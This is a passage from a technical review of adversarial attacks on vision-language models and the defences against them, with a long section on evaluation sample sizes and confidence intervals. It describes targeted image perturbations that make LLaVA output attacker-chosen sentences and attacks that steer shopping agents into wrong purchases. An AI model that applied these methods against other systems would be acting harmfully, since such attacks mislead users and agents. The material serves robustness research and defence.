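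LLaVA's accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 74.5% on clean images to 2.9% at a perturbation size of 2/255 and 0.0% at 4/255. On TextVQA, which has questions about text in photographs, it fell from 37.1% to 0.5% and 0.0% at the same sizes. The attacked scores come from 500 random images per dataset and the clean scores from all available images, but that difference can't explain such large drops. Guessing from the question alone would score far above zero, so the altered images must have misled LLaVA.

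In *SmoothShift*, the same model kept 30.3% on the same dataset at 4/255, so most of the 30-point gap probably comes from a difference in attack strength. A score under attack is an upper limit on the model's score against the best possible attack, which could be much lower.

For the targeted attacks, Schlarmann and colleagues paired each of 25 images with each of six target texts, including "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." LLaVA produced the exact text in all 150 trials at both 2/255 and 4/255. These attacks ran for 10,000 iterations, and attacks with only 500 iterations succeeded much less often.

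### Defences and what they cost

The main defence is adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it to give the right output anyway. Schlarmann and colleagues applied this to LLaVA's vision encoder alone. Their method, FARE, minimises

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\right\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ is the new one. Ten steps of PGD find an altered image $z$ whose vectors are far from the original encoder's vectors for the clean image $x$, and training then pulls them back. The new encoder still gives similar vectors to the old one on clean images, so it can replace it in LLaVA without any retraining of the language model. The training costs about 0.2% as much as training CLIP did.

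With an encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 68.3% on clean VQA v2 images and 30.5% on images perturbed at 4/255. None of the 150 targeted attacks succeeded, though this does not prove that the true success rate is zero. With an encoder trained at 2/255, LLaVA scored higher on clean images (71.7%) but lower at 4/255 (23.0%), and it produced the target text in 3 of the 150 trials.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often someone attacks. The original encoder is 6.2 points more accurate on clean images, and the hardened one is 30.5 points more accurate on images attacked at 4/255, so the hardened encoder has the higher average accuracy once more than about one image in six is attacked. This average counts every wrong answer equally, so it understates the value of the defence wherever one attacker-chosen answer could do serious harm.

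Two later studies repeated the test on VQA v2 with new defences. The 2025 rows in the table come from *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which used 500 images for each attacked score. The 2026 rows come from *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning*, which used 1,000 samples.

| Test | Vision encoder in LLaVA | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy at 4/255, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Original CLIP | 74.5 | 0.0 |
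| 2024 | FARE | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| 2025 | Original CLIP | 71.5 | 0.3 |
| 2025 | FARE | 66.4 | 30.5 |
| 2025 | ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 59.6 |
| 2025 | ΔCLIP, with LLaVA also trained on attacks at 4/255 | 73.8 | 64.9 |
| 2025 | ΔCLIP, with LLaVA also trained on attacks at 8/255 | 69.5 | 61.0 |
| 2026 | Original CLIP | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| 2026 | FARE, retrained on other images | 67.6 | 33.0 |
| 2026 | Dual adversarial fine-tuning | 66.7 | 34.5 |

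The large improvement comes from ΔCLIP. Its developers trained an encoder from scratch on attacked images, using about 5.8 billion samples over three stages, rather than briefly adjusting a finished one. They could then also attack LLaVA while training it to answer questions about pictures. Some of the gain may come from ΔCLIP being larger than LLaVA's usual encoder and having learned from different images.

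ΔCLIP also looks better than the original on clean images in the table, but in a separate test with the higher-resolution version of CLIP, it scored 75.9% and the original 76.6%. That loss of less than a point is still far smaller than FARE's. Also training LLaVA on attacks at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by several more points but raises accuracy at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%.

Dual adversarial fine-tuning adds human-written captions to the training so that an attacked image's vectors stay close to those of its caption. It scores 1.5 points higher than FARE at 4/255 but 0.9 lower on clean images, so it barely changes the trade-off between robustness and performance on clean images.

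In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) took large encoders that other researchers had trained against attacks and retrained the rest of LLaVA around them. The larger of their two models scored 49.3% on VQA v2 at 4/255, compared with 28.9% for FARE. The loss of accuracy on clean images is clearer on TextVQA, which tests reading text. The model scored 24.3% on clean images, little more than half the original LLaVA's 44.1%. At 4/255, it scored 14.5% and the original scored zero.

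Malik and colleagues also gave LLaVA a hardened encoder and the original CLIP together, which restored accuracy on clean images but removed most of the protection. They measured captions with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches ones people wrote. Good models score above 100. Under an attack at 4/255 that takes less computation, LLaVA scored 93 with the hardened encoder alone and 18 with CLIP added.

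These defences work best near the budget used in training. At 4/255, no targeted attack succeeded against FARE in any of the three studies that tested this. At 8/255, attacks succeeded in 1 of 60 trials in *Double Visual Defense* and in 9 of 75 in *Robust-LLaVA*, where they ran for twice as many iterations. At 16/255, attacks succeeded in 39 of 60 trials against FARE, but in only 2 of 60 against the best ΔCLIP model.

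A targeted attack that fails to produce its target text can still make the model's answer worse. When Malik and colleagues ran targeted attacks at 8/255, LLaVA with FARE produced the target text in only 12% of trials, but its average caption score was 54, compared with 110 for their own model. Evaluations therefore need to measure correctness as well as attack success rate.

Hardening also made the encoders more sensitive to some ordinary corruptions. As fog increased from the mildest to the strongest level, FARE lost 84% of its caption score and the original CLIP lost 14%. For reduced contrast, the losses were 94% and 31%. FARE did slightly better than the original only on JPEG compression and elastic distortion. Malik and colleagues' own model was less sensitive than the original to most kinds of noise, but it lost 57% in fog and 96% under reduced contrast. If an outdoor camera system is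 unlikely to be attacked, switching to one of these encoders could easily make it perform worse overall.

### Attacks with less access

Many companies build on open models, so an attacker may know a product's vision encoder without knowing the rest. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested this situation on four small open models. They had full access to each model's encoder, which held 1.6% to 18% of the model's parameters, and ran 50 iterations on each of 1,000 images.

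| Model | Untargeted success, % | Targeted success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 to 97.7 | 9.2 to 25.0 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 41.2 to 47.1 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.4 to 99.8 | 26.4 to 29.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 to 97.1 | 1.6 to 2.0 |

The ranges cover three budgets. An untargeted attack succeeded if it changed the meaning of the model's one-sentence description, and a targeted attack succeeded if it made the description fit another, randomly chosen picture. The targeted attack is difficult because it might have to make the model describe a picture of a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp.

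Zini and colleagues used perturbation budgets of about 13/255, 26/255 and 51/255. They call these perturbations imperceptible, but Schlarmann and colleagues thought an attentive user could notice perturbations of 4/255. Zini and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether two descriptions differed, and they do not report how often random noise of the same size changed the description. Some of the untargeted successes may therefore be changes in wording, or damage that random noise would also have caused.

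Transfer attacks, which need no access to the target model, work well between models that share an encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to fool OpenFlamingo at 4/255, then tested them on LLaVA, which uses the same CLIP encoder. LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5, but it stayed above 93 with any of the hardened encoders.

Perturbations transfer less easily to a model with a different encoder. In *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues computed perturbations on one public CLIP model and never queried the targets. None of the open targets used that CLIP model as its encoder. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the test covered 1,000 photographs with 5,162 questions from VQA v2.

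| Model | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under attack, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.0 | 52.4 | 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.5 | 54.2 | 25 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 81.5 | 60.2 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7 | 57.9 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 62.2 | 19 |
| Claude 4.5 | 72.4 | 61.4 | 11 |
| LLaVA with a Robust CLIP encoder | 68.3 | 65.2 | 3 |
| Robust-LLaVA | 65.6 | 64.6 | 1 |

GPT-5 dropped about as much as LLaVA-OneVision, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Claude 4.5 dropped the least of the three closed models, mostly because it started lower, and it ended slightly below GPT-5.

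The attack also damaged captions more than short answers. GPT-4o rated how well each caption matched the meaning of human-written captions, and GPT-5's rating fell from 84 to 42 out of 100. Part of the reason for the difference is that models can guess short answers. Averaged over models, accuracy fell by 14 points on yes/no questions and by 29 on open-ended questions. Li and colleagues suggest that yes/no accuracy fell less because it is hard to completely reverse the meaning of a prominent object. A simpler explanation is that a model that can't make out the picture will still get about half of the yes/no questions right.

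Li and colleagues trained part of the attack on the same collection of photographs and captions from which they drew the 1,000 test images, so their results may overstate how well it works on pictures from elsewhere.

The two hardened models scored highest under this attack but lowest on clean images. The model with the Robust CLIP encoder would have higher average accuracy than LLaVA-OneVision only if nearly three quarters of all images were attacked. LLaVA-OneVision is newer than LLaVA-1.5, on which the hardened models are based, so hardening did not cause the whole gap in clean accuracy. Even so, hardening is much harder to justify against an attacker who can only transfer perturbations from another model than against one with full access to the target model.

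### Shopping agents, robots and wrinkled surfaces

An agent that misreads a picture can buy the wrong item or make the wrong movement. Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, built a small online shop to test this. A program took a screenshot of the shop and passed it to the model with a command such as "buy a sweater", then carried out the click that the model chose. The attacker could alter one product's picture, within a perturbation budget of 16/255, to try to make the agent buy that product instead of the right one.

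The study tested three attacks. PGD and the closely related Basic Iterative Method, which starts from the unaltered image, used the full weights of the model under attack. The third used only four public CLIP encoders. Each condition had 630 trials.

| Condition | LLaVA-1.5-7B, correct purchases, % | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correct purchases, % |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.2 | 98.3 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 47.4 | 93.5 |
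| PGD | 46.2 | 92.3 |
| CLIP encoders | 33.1 | 84.5 |

The paper gives attack success rates of 52.6% to 66.9% for LLaVA and 6.5% to 15.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. It defines success as the agent buying the attacker's product, but the figures are 100% minus the rate of correct purchases. They therefore include any other failed purchase and the mistakes agents make without an attack, which occur in 9.8% of LLaVA's trials. The attacks themselves lowered the rate of correct purchases by 43 to 57 percentage points for LLaVA and 5 to 14 for Qwen2.5-VL.

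*AdvEDM* points out that full access to the model is a less realistic assumption for robots and vehicles. It also notes that cruder attacks, which wipe out most of the scene, limit what an attacker can achieve because what the model sees no longer fits its task. To steer a robot towards a particular wrong action, an attacker must change one part of the scene and leave the rest believable.

Some attacks on embodied systems have nevertheless been severe. Paredes La Torre reports that Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) reduced a robot's task success to 0% by placing a small adversarial patch in its camera view. A patch is a visible area, like a sticker, within which the attacker can change the pixels without limit, so it has no ε. Zini and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2024) on driving models, in which vehicles left their intended path in 70% of physical trials. Random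 noise also makes robot control models fail, at rates that differ by the type of noise. The failure rate under an attack is therefore hard to interpret without the rate under comparable noise.

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, studied wrinkles like those that form on paper, posters and cloth. Their software bends the picture according to a few settings, such as the strength and spacing of the folds, and adds matching light and shade. A genetic algorithm then searches for settings that make a CLIP model misclassify the picture. It tries many combinations and keeps and recombines the best, so it needs the model's outputs but not its gradients. Once it finds a failure, it searches for a more natural-looking wrinkle that still causes a misclassification.

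Hu and colleagues added simulated wrinkles to 300 photographs and tested LLaVA-1.5 and five other models on them. They report that the models' captions and answers became significantly worse, and more so than under three earlier attacks based on shadows and lighting. They did not test the effect of real wrinkles by creasing printed pictures and photographing them again.

It is also unclear how much the search contributed to the damage. Elastic distortion, which bends a picture locally without any search, lowers accuracy by 25 points in VLM-RobustBench at high severity. Testing random wrinkles of the same strength would separate the effect of the search from the effect of wrinkling itself.

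### Are newer models harder to attack?

Qwen2.5-VL did much better than the older LLaVA-1.5 in the shop. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports a similar pattern for closed models. One transfer attack succeeded in about 69% of attempts against two small GPT-4.1 models, but in 33% and 47% against their GPT-5 counterparts. Either the newer models are more robust or the attacks are less suited to them.

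The GPT result is hard to interpret because the attack altered both the picture and the caption, and the model was then asked whether the two matched. Some altered captions may no longer have matched their pictures, and in those cases "no" was the correct answer even though it counted as a success for the attacker.

For Qwen2.5-VL there is more evidence, because several groups have attacked it in different ways.

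| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA model in the same study |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, PGD | correct purchases down 6 points | down 44 points (LLaVA-1.5) |
| Shop, CLIP encoders | correct purchases down 14 points | down 57 points (LLaVA-1.5) |
| Transfer from one CLIP model | VQA v2 accuracy down 29 points | down 21 points (LLaVA-OneVision) |
| Targeted, plain PGD | 38% success | 66% success (LLaVA-1.5) |
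| Targeted, attack on the model's attention | 92% success | 93% success (LLaVA-1.5) |

The last two rows, from *Attention Hijacking* (2026), are the most informative. Qwen2.5-VL looks considerably more robust than LLaVA against plain PGD, although the results varied widely. The difference almost disappears with an attack that manipulates how the model distributes its attention. Plain PGD also succeeded in 92% of attempts against InternVL-2.5 and 98% against DeepSeek-VL. Both models are newer than LLaVA-1.5, so newer models are not generally harder to attack, even with the same method.

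Other results also suggest that Qwen2.5-VL's apparent robustness depends on the attack. Zini and colleagues ran an attack through the whole 3-billion-parameter version for more than 20 minutes without success, but an attack through the encoder alone succeeded in about 100 seconds. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), one attack damaged Qwen2.5-VL's output steadily more as the budget grew, while another did almost no damage at any of those budgets.

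The attacks in the shop experiment also show signs of being weak. PGD used LLaVA's full weights and a budget of 16/255, but 46% of purchases were still correct. Schlarmann and colleagues made the same model output exact sentences every time with an eighth of that budget. One likely reason for the difference is that the altered picture was only part of a screenshot, which the software resized for the model, and resizing can blur a perturbation. Paredes La Torre's formula for PGD, as written, would also make the correct answer more likely, but his appendix describes aiming for a chosen wrong action, so this is probably a notation error.

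The attack through CLIP encoders did more damage than PGD, which was interpreted as a sign that it is a more effective method. But one of the four encoders was the 336-pixel CLIP model that LLaVA-1.5 uses. The comparison between the two models was therefore unequal, because the attacker effectively had access to LLaVA's vision encoder, while Qwen2.5-VL has its own.

Checking whether success falls as the perturbation budget grows can expose some poorly fitting attacks. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot get worse. In Zini and colleagues' targeted test, success against Phi-3.5-Vision fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.6%, when the budget quadrupled. The search was probably failing to find perturbations that exist, so the low rate is poor evidence that Phi resists targeted attacks.

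Some evidence suggests real differences between models. Li and colleagues found that InternVL3 models with a 6-billion-parameter vision encoder held up better than those with a 300-million-parameter one, while a larger language model made little difference for Qwen2.5-VL. A larger language model would not help if the errors were already in the visual tokens it received. But they computed their perturbations on a CLIP model about the size of the smaller encoder, so the larger encoder may have held up better because it resembles that model less.

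Poorly fitting attacks therefore better explain the low rates for Qwen2.5-VL. A poor fit could also affect other comparisons that run one attack on two different designs, including Fox and colleagues' comparison of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision. Outside researchers can't compute gradients through GPT-5 and other closed models, so a low transfer rate is only a lower limit on how often a better-equipped attacker would succeed.

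## Why are these models tested on a few hundred images?

These models are tested on a few hundred images mainly because testing takes a lot of computation. An attack can take hundreds of passes through the model for every image, and a corruption benchmark may repeat every question under more than a hundred conditions. But computation doesn't explain the exact numbers. Attack studies use 500 images largely because they copied an earlier protocol, and published run times suggest that some could have used several thousand.

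### How 500 became the usual number

| Study | Test | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein, 2023 | Untargeted attacks | 1,000 per dataset |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024 | Untargeted attacks | 500 per dataset |
| | Targeted attacks | 25 images for each of 6 texts |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 (ΔCLIP) | Untargeted attacks | 500 per dataset |
| | Targeted attacks | 10 images for each of 6 texts |
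| Wang and colleagues, 2026 (dual fine-tuning) | Untargeted attacks | 1,000 per dataset |
| *Investigating Adversarial Robustness*, 2026 | Untargeted attacks | 500 per dataset |
| | Targeted attacks | 25 images, 3 texts each |
| Sui and colleagues, 2025 | Corruptions | 849 of about 4,000 questions |
| Saxena and colleagues, 2026 | Corruptions | 20% samples: 869 and 532 questions, as reported |

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked 1,000 items per dataset for 500 iterations each, the most their computing resources allowed. A year later, for Robust CLIP, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked each image more thoroughly but used half as many. They used 1,000 images per dataset to attack CLIP without a language model, and every available item when there was no attack. The samples were larger when each image took less computation,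 which is consistent with computation being the limit.

Later studies copied the protocol. Wang and colleagues used it for ΔCLIP in 2025, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* still followed it in June 2026. These papers explain their procedure by citing computing time, not the precision of the results.

Wang and colleagues copied the sample size of 500 from earlier work but drew their own images, and they warned that earlier published scores were not directly comparable with theirs.

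### The cost of an attack

To answer a question about a clean image, the model only has to run forwards. Each attack iteration needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, and the backward pass typically costs about twice as much. The total for a study is roughly

$$\text{passes} = \text{images}\times\text{iterations}\times 2\times\text{budgets}\times\text{models}.$$

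On VQA v2, the Robust CLIP attack targets the five most common human answers in turn, with 100 iterations for each. It then runs once more at higher numerical precision, and twice more to make the model answer "Maybe" and then "Word". If these three extra runs also take 100 iterations each, a question that the model keeps getting right takes 800 iterations. With 500 images, two budgets and ten combinations of model and encoder, the upper limit for one dataset is 8 million iterations, or 16 million passes counting forward and backward passes separately. The real number is lower because the attack skips any question on which the model already scores zero.

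The table compares four designs, each for one model at one budget.

| Attack | Trials | Iterations per trial, at most | Total iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein, untargeted | 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, untargeted | 500 | 800 | 400,000 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, targeted | 150 | 10,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Wang and colleagues (2026), untargeted | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |

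The targeted test needs the most computation, so researchers run the fewest trials on it, with only 25 images per text. In their 2026 study of dual adversarial fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues could use twice as many images because they ran at most two stages of 100 iterations on each image.

Testing more images with fewer attack iterations on each can make a model look much more robust than it is. Schlarmann and Hein ran targeted attacks on 100 images at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The success rate was 12% after 100 iterations, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. With the same 500,000 total iterations, they could have attacked 5,000 images for 100 iterations each, but they would have got a very precise estimate of the 100-iteration success rate, which is far below the 83% that the longer attack reached.

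The same problem affects untargeted attacks. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness*, unprotected LLaVA still scored 26% on VQA v2 at 8/255 after a 100-iteration attack aimed at a single answer. The stronger multi-stage attack reduced the score to zero.

Run times show how much computation limits the sample size. Schlarmann and colleagues reported that their attack took an average of 40 minutes on samples of 200 items, compared with 5 hours 8 minutes for the 2023 attack. That is 12 seconds per item instead of 92. At the faster rate, 500 questions take 100 minutes, while the 214,000 questions in the VQA v2 validation set would take about 30 days for one model at one perturbation budget.

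Most groups can't attack the whole set, but attacking 5,000 questions would take only about 17 hours. Repeating that for 80 combinations of model, encoder, dataset and budget, as in Robust CLIP, would take a lot of compute, but settling a single comparison between two encoders would be quite manageable.

### The cost of a corruption sweep

Corruption studies need no gradients, so each answer is much cheaper. The number of conditions uses up the saving. Saxena and colleagues asked every question under 133 altered settings, once with the clean image and once with no image. For 1,401 questions and 11 models, the total is

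$$135 \times 1{,}401 \times 11 \approx 2.1\text{ million answers}.$$

At one second per answer, that would take 24 days on one machine. The full benchmarks would take about 120 days. Saxena and colleagues say they sampled to keep the full sweep tractable.

They could also have kept all the questions and tested 27 settings instead of 135, for the same total of 2.1 million answers. Testing fewer settings would measure the damage from each one more precisely, but would be less likely to reveal that glass blur does unusual damage. Usama and colleagues tested only one model, so they could use as many as 12,578 questions.

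### Choosing which images to test

The attack studies in the table mostly use simple random samples, in which every item has the same chance of selection. Such a sample gives the right result on average, but any one draw can contain too many items of some kind. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are about charts, where a corruption lowers the score by 20 points, and half are about photographs, where it lowers the score by 2. The true drop is 11 points. A random sample of 500 might include 270 chart questions, and the measured drop would be 11.7 even if the drop measured within each group were exactly right.

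Stratified sampling fixes each category's share of the sample in advance, so no category is over- or under-represented by chance. Saxena and colleagues did this for MMBench's question types and MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects. They also fixed the random seed, which makes the draw repeatable. Stratifying makes the overall figure somewhat more reliable, but the categories can still be small. With 532 questions spread over 30 subjects, each subject has about 18, too few to show whether a model does worse on blurred pictures in economics than in art.

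A researcher can also pick the items that seem most informative. This is efficient for telling models apart, because a question that every model answers correctly under every corruption does nothing to separate them. But it distorts the size of the drop. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with clean and blurred images:

| Result under blur | Questions | Right when clean | Right when blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
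| Unchanged | 90 | 72 | 72 |
| Changed | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 81 | 73 |

The true drop is 8 points. Suppose the researcher keeps all ten questions whose result changed and a typical ten of the others, eight of which the model gets right both times. Accuracy on these 20 questions falls from 85% (17 right) to 45% (9 right). The measured drop for the same model is now 40 points, five times the true one.

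Researchers can correct the distortion by weighting the questions. Each of the ten unchanged questions represents nine in the original set, so counting each one nine times restores the totals of 81 and 73 right answers. This works only if every kind of question had some chance of being selected and the researchers know that chance.

Sui and colleagues used a selection of this kind for Bench-C. They ran three small models on about 4,000 questions and measured how much each model's answers varied across the five severities of each corruption. For a question with $K$ options, where the model picks option $k$ a share $\pi_k$ of the time, the measure is

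$$\frac{1-\sum_k \pi_k^2}{1-1/K}.$$

With four options, the answers A, A, A, A, A score 0, and A, A, A, B, B score 0.64. Sui and colleagues averaged this score over corruptions and models, removed every question that scored 0, and ranked the rest by combining the score with how different each question was from those already chosen. They kept the 849 questions with above-average combined scores.

The paper describes the selection as "not intentionally biased towards difficult samples". That is fair with respect to difficulty, since a question scores 0 and drops out if each of the three models always picks the same wrong option. But the selection is biased towards questions with unstable answers, which matters because instability is close to what the benchmark measures. The main results also give more weight to the more unstable questions, whereas recovering the drop on the original 4,000 would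 require giving them less.

The inflation is probably much smaller than in the 20-question example, because the three models used to choose the questions are not among the 13 that Sui and colleagues tested. The measure also misses some failures because it compares the corrupted answers only with one another. If a model answers a question correctly on the clean image but gives the same wrong answer at all five severities, the question scores 0 for that corruption. Sui and colleagues also call Bench-C a stress test, and it is best read as one. Its average drops do not estimate what a user would lose on ordinary questions.

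### How close does a subset come to the full test?

Researchers have directly checked small samples for image classifiers, which only assign a picture to a category. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the accuracy of many hardened classifiers under a standard attack. In 2022, researchers repeated the attack on 512 random images and compared 25 of the results with the leaderboard's. They concluded that most accuracies differed by less than 1.5 percentage points and that the ranking stayed the same.

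Sixteen of the 25 individual figures differ by less than 1.5 points, and the largest difference is 3.0. Three pairs of classifiers listed in the same comparison swap places, although the two classifiers in each pair were less than a point apart on the leaderboard.

An error of three points is too small to account for a large gap. The hardened classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, scored at least 56% on the leaderboard, while an undefended one scored zero in the same researchers' tests. By the same reasoning, 500 images are plenty to show that LLaVA's accuracy collapses under a strong attack.

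Comparisons between defences are often much closer. At 4/255, dual adversarial fine-tuning beats FARE by an average of 0.9 points over four question-answering datasets, leading by 1 to 2 points on three and trailing by 0.7 on TextVQA. Differences of this size are well within the errors in the classifier check.

Some of the sampling error cancels when researchers test both models on the same images. In one group, 10 of 11 classifiers scored higher on the 512 images than on the leaderboard, which suggests the sample was slightly easy for all of them. But the error cancels only within a study, and researchers often compare their score with one from another paper that used a different sample.

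Schlarmann and colleagues in 2024 and Wang and colleagues in 2025 ran the same attack procedure on LLaVA with the same two hardened encoders, FARE and TeCoA. Each group used its own set of 500 images. TeCoA, the older design, learns from attacked images with category labels.

| Test at 4/255 | Encoder | 2024 sample | 2025 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2, accuracy % | FARE | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| | TeCoA | 31.7 | 31.3 |
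| TextVQA, accuracy % | FARE | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| | TeCoA | 9.3 | 10.5 |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | FARE | 40.9 | 52.8 |
| | TeCoA | 35.3 | 41.1 |

The question-answering scores agree to within about a point, which is closer than one might expect from 500 images, but the leader on TextVQA changes from FARE in the 2024 sample to TeCoA in the 2025 one. The caption scores differ by as much as 12 points. Something in the set-up besides the sample must also have changed, because the clean scores differ too (102.4 and 106.8 for FARE's captions), and both groups computed those on all available images.

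### Estimating the full score from a few items

Attack studies could get more out of their 500 images at almost no cost, because they already have clean answers for the whole dataset. Suppose a model gets 74.5% of all questions right on clean images but 77.5% of the 500 in the sample, so the sample is slightly easy. Within the sample, it scores 40% under attack on the questions it got right when clean and 10% on the others. The plain score under attack is

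$$0.775\times 40 + 0.225\times 10 = 33.3\%.$$

Using the shares from the full dataset instead gives

$$0.745\times 40 + 0.255\times 10 = 32.4\%.$$

The correction is less than a percentage point, but so are some of the differences these papers report. It removes only the error from drawing too many easy questions. The 40% and 10% are still estimated from a few hundred images, so they have sampling error too.

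A more ambitious method uses the past answers of many other models to group questions that those models tended to get right or wrong together. It then tests a new model on one question from each group and weights each result by the size of the group. A hundred questions can replace thousands this way if the new model fails in roughly the same pattern as the old ones.

It is reasonable to expect a hundred chosen questions to predict a model's full score on clean images, because many models have already answered the same benchmarks. Assuming the same under attack is much riskier, because there are few past results to learn from and a new defence may change which questions a model gets wrong. Before relying on the method for attacked images, researchers would need to attack at least one hardened model on several thousand questions and check how well the chosen hundred predict the result.

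## How much can a few hundred images establish?

Five hundred images are enough to show that an attack has destroyed a model's accuracy, but usually too few to show which of two similar defences is better. An accuracy near 50% measured on 500 questions is uncertain by about 4 points either way, and halving that uncertainty takes four times as many questions. Even these figures assume the questions are independent, but in some studies thousands of answers come from a handful of images.

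### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a researcher draws questions at random from a very large pool on which the model's true accuracy is $p$. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the average score is $p$. The variance of a score is its mean squared distance from that average:

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

The variances of independent scores add up, so the total of $n$ scores has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ gives the accuracy and divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

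$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When $n$ is large, about 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy $p$. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Because $p$ is unknown, the measured accuracy replaces it in the standard error formula. The table gives the half-width of this interval, which is 1.96 standard errors.

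| Questions | Half-width at 50% accuracy, points | Half-width at 90% accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The repeated tests of hardened image classifiers on 512 images roughly fit the standard error formula. At 60% accuracy, the standard error for 512 images is 2.2 points, so about half of the 25 results should fall within 1.5 points of their leaderboard figures, and 16 did.

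VQA v2 gives partial credit, so its scores are not all 0 or 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the variance from the scores themselves in such cases, because $p(1-p)$ makes the interval too wide. Suppose 60% of answers score 1, 20% score 0.6 and 20% score 0. The average is 72%, and with 500 questions the half-width is 3.4 points. Using $p(1-p)$ would give 3.9.

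The interval also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones, which makes sense if the aim is to learn about the model's ability. Someone who only wants the score on the full benchmark can multiply the standard error by $\sqrt{1-f}$, where $f$ is the share of the benchmark tested. This narrows the interval by 11% when a study tests a fifth of the benchmark, but makes no practical difference when it tests 500 questions out of 214,000.

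### Checking the number of questions

The formula needs the right $n$, and sometimes the printed scores don't fit the $n$ that a paper states. In a test of $n$ right-or-wrong questions, each question is worth $100/n$ percentage points, so only multiples of that amount are possible scores.

The clean MMMU-Pro scores in the March 2026 version of VLM-RobustBench fit a sample of 324 questions, not the 532 that Saxena and colleagues report. The score of 31.5%, for example, is 102 correct answers out of 324. The smallest drops listed for individual models also fit 324, since they are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.2 points, in steps of about 0.31. One question changes a score by 0.31 points in a sample of 324, but by 0.19 in a sample of 532.

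The MMBench figure of 869 questions is also slightly wrong. For Gemma 3, the paper gives seven drops to two decimal places: 5.51, 10.08, 11.37, 12.90, 13.25, 23.45 and 32.12 points. All seven correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 853, and none does out of 869.

The 16 missing MMBench questions hardly matter. Having 324 MMMU-Pro questions instead of 532 makes every interval on that benchmark about 28% wider. If the missing questions also had something in common, such as several images each, the results would describe only the kinds of question that remained.

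### Rates near zero

The usual interval works badly when nearly all the outcomes are the same. In the Robust CLIP study, LLaVA with a vision encoder hardened at 2/255 produced the attacker's sentence in 3 of 150 trials, or 2%. The usual interval runs from −0.2% to 4.2%, although a success rate can't be negative. For 0 of 150, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly.

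The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate value of the true rate. It keeps every $p$ for which the measured rate $\hat p$ is close enough:

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

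For 3 of 150, the interval runs from 0.7% to 5.7%.

A Bayesian interval combines the test results with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. If every rate was equally plausible, $k$ successes in $n$ trials give a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. For 3 successes in 150 trials, the middle 95% of this distribution also runs from 0.7% to 5.7%. The prior has more influence when there are fewer trials, which is helpful if earlier studies support it but misleading otherwise.

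Miller recommends the usual confidence interval for tests with many questions, and considers it unnecessary in simple designs to bootstrap (draw many new samples from the observed results and see how much the average varies). That advice suits an accuracy of 60% on 1,000 questions, but not targeted attacks on hardened models, where a study may have 60 or 150 trials and almost no successes. Bootstrapping wouldn't help there either, because if all 150 trials fail, every new sample will contain only failures.

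A rough rule is to use the usual interval only with at least ten outcomes of each kind, and the Wilson interval otherwise. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library that computes Wilson intervals and exact binomial intervals, which tend to be somewhat wider.

### Comparing answers on the same images

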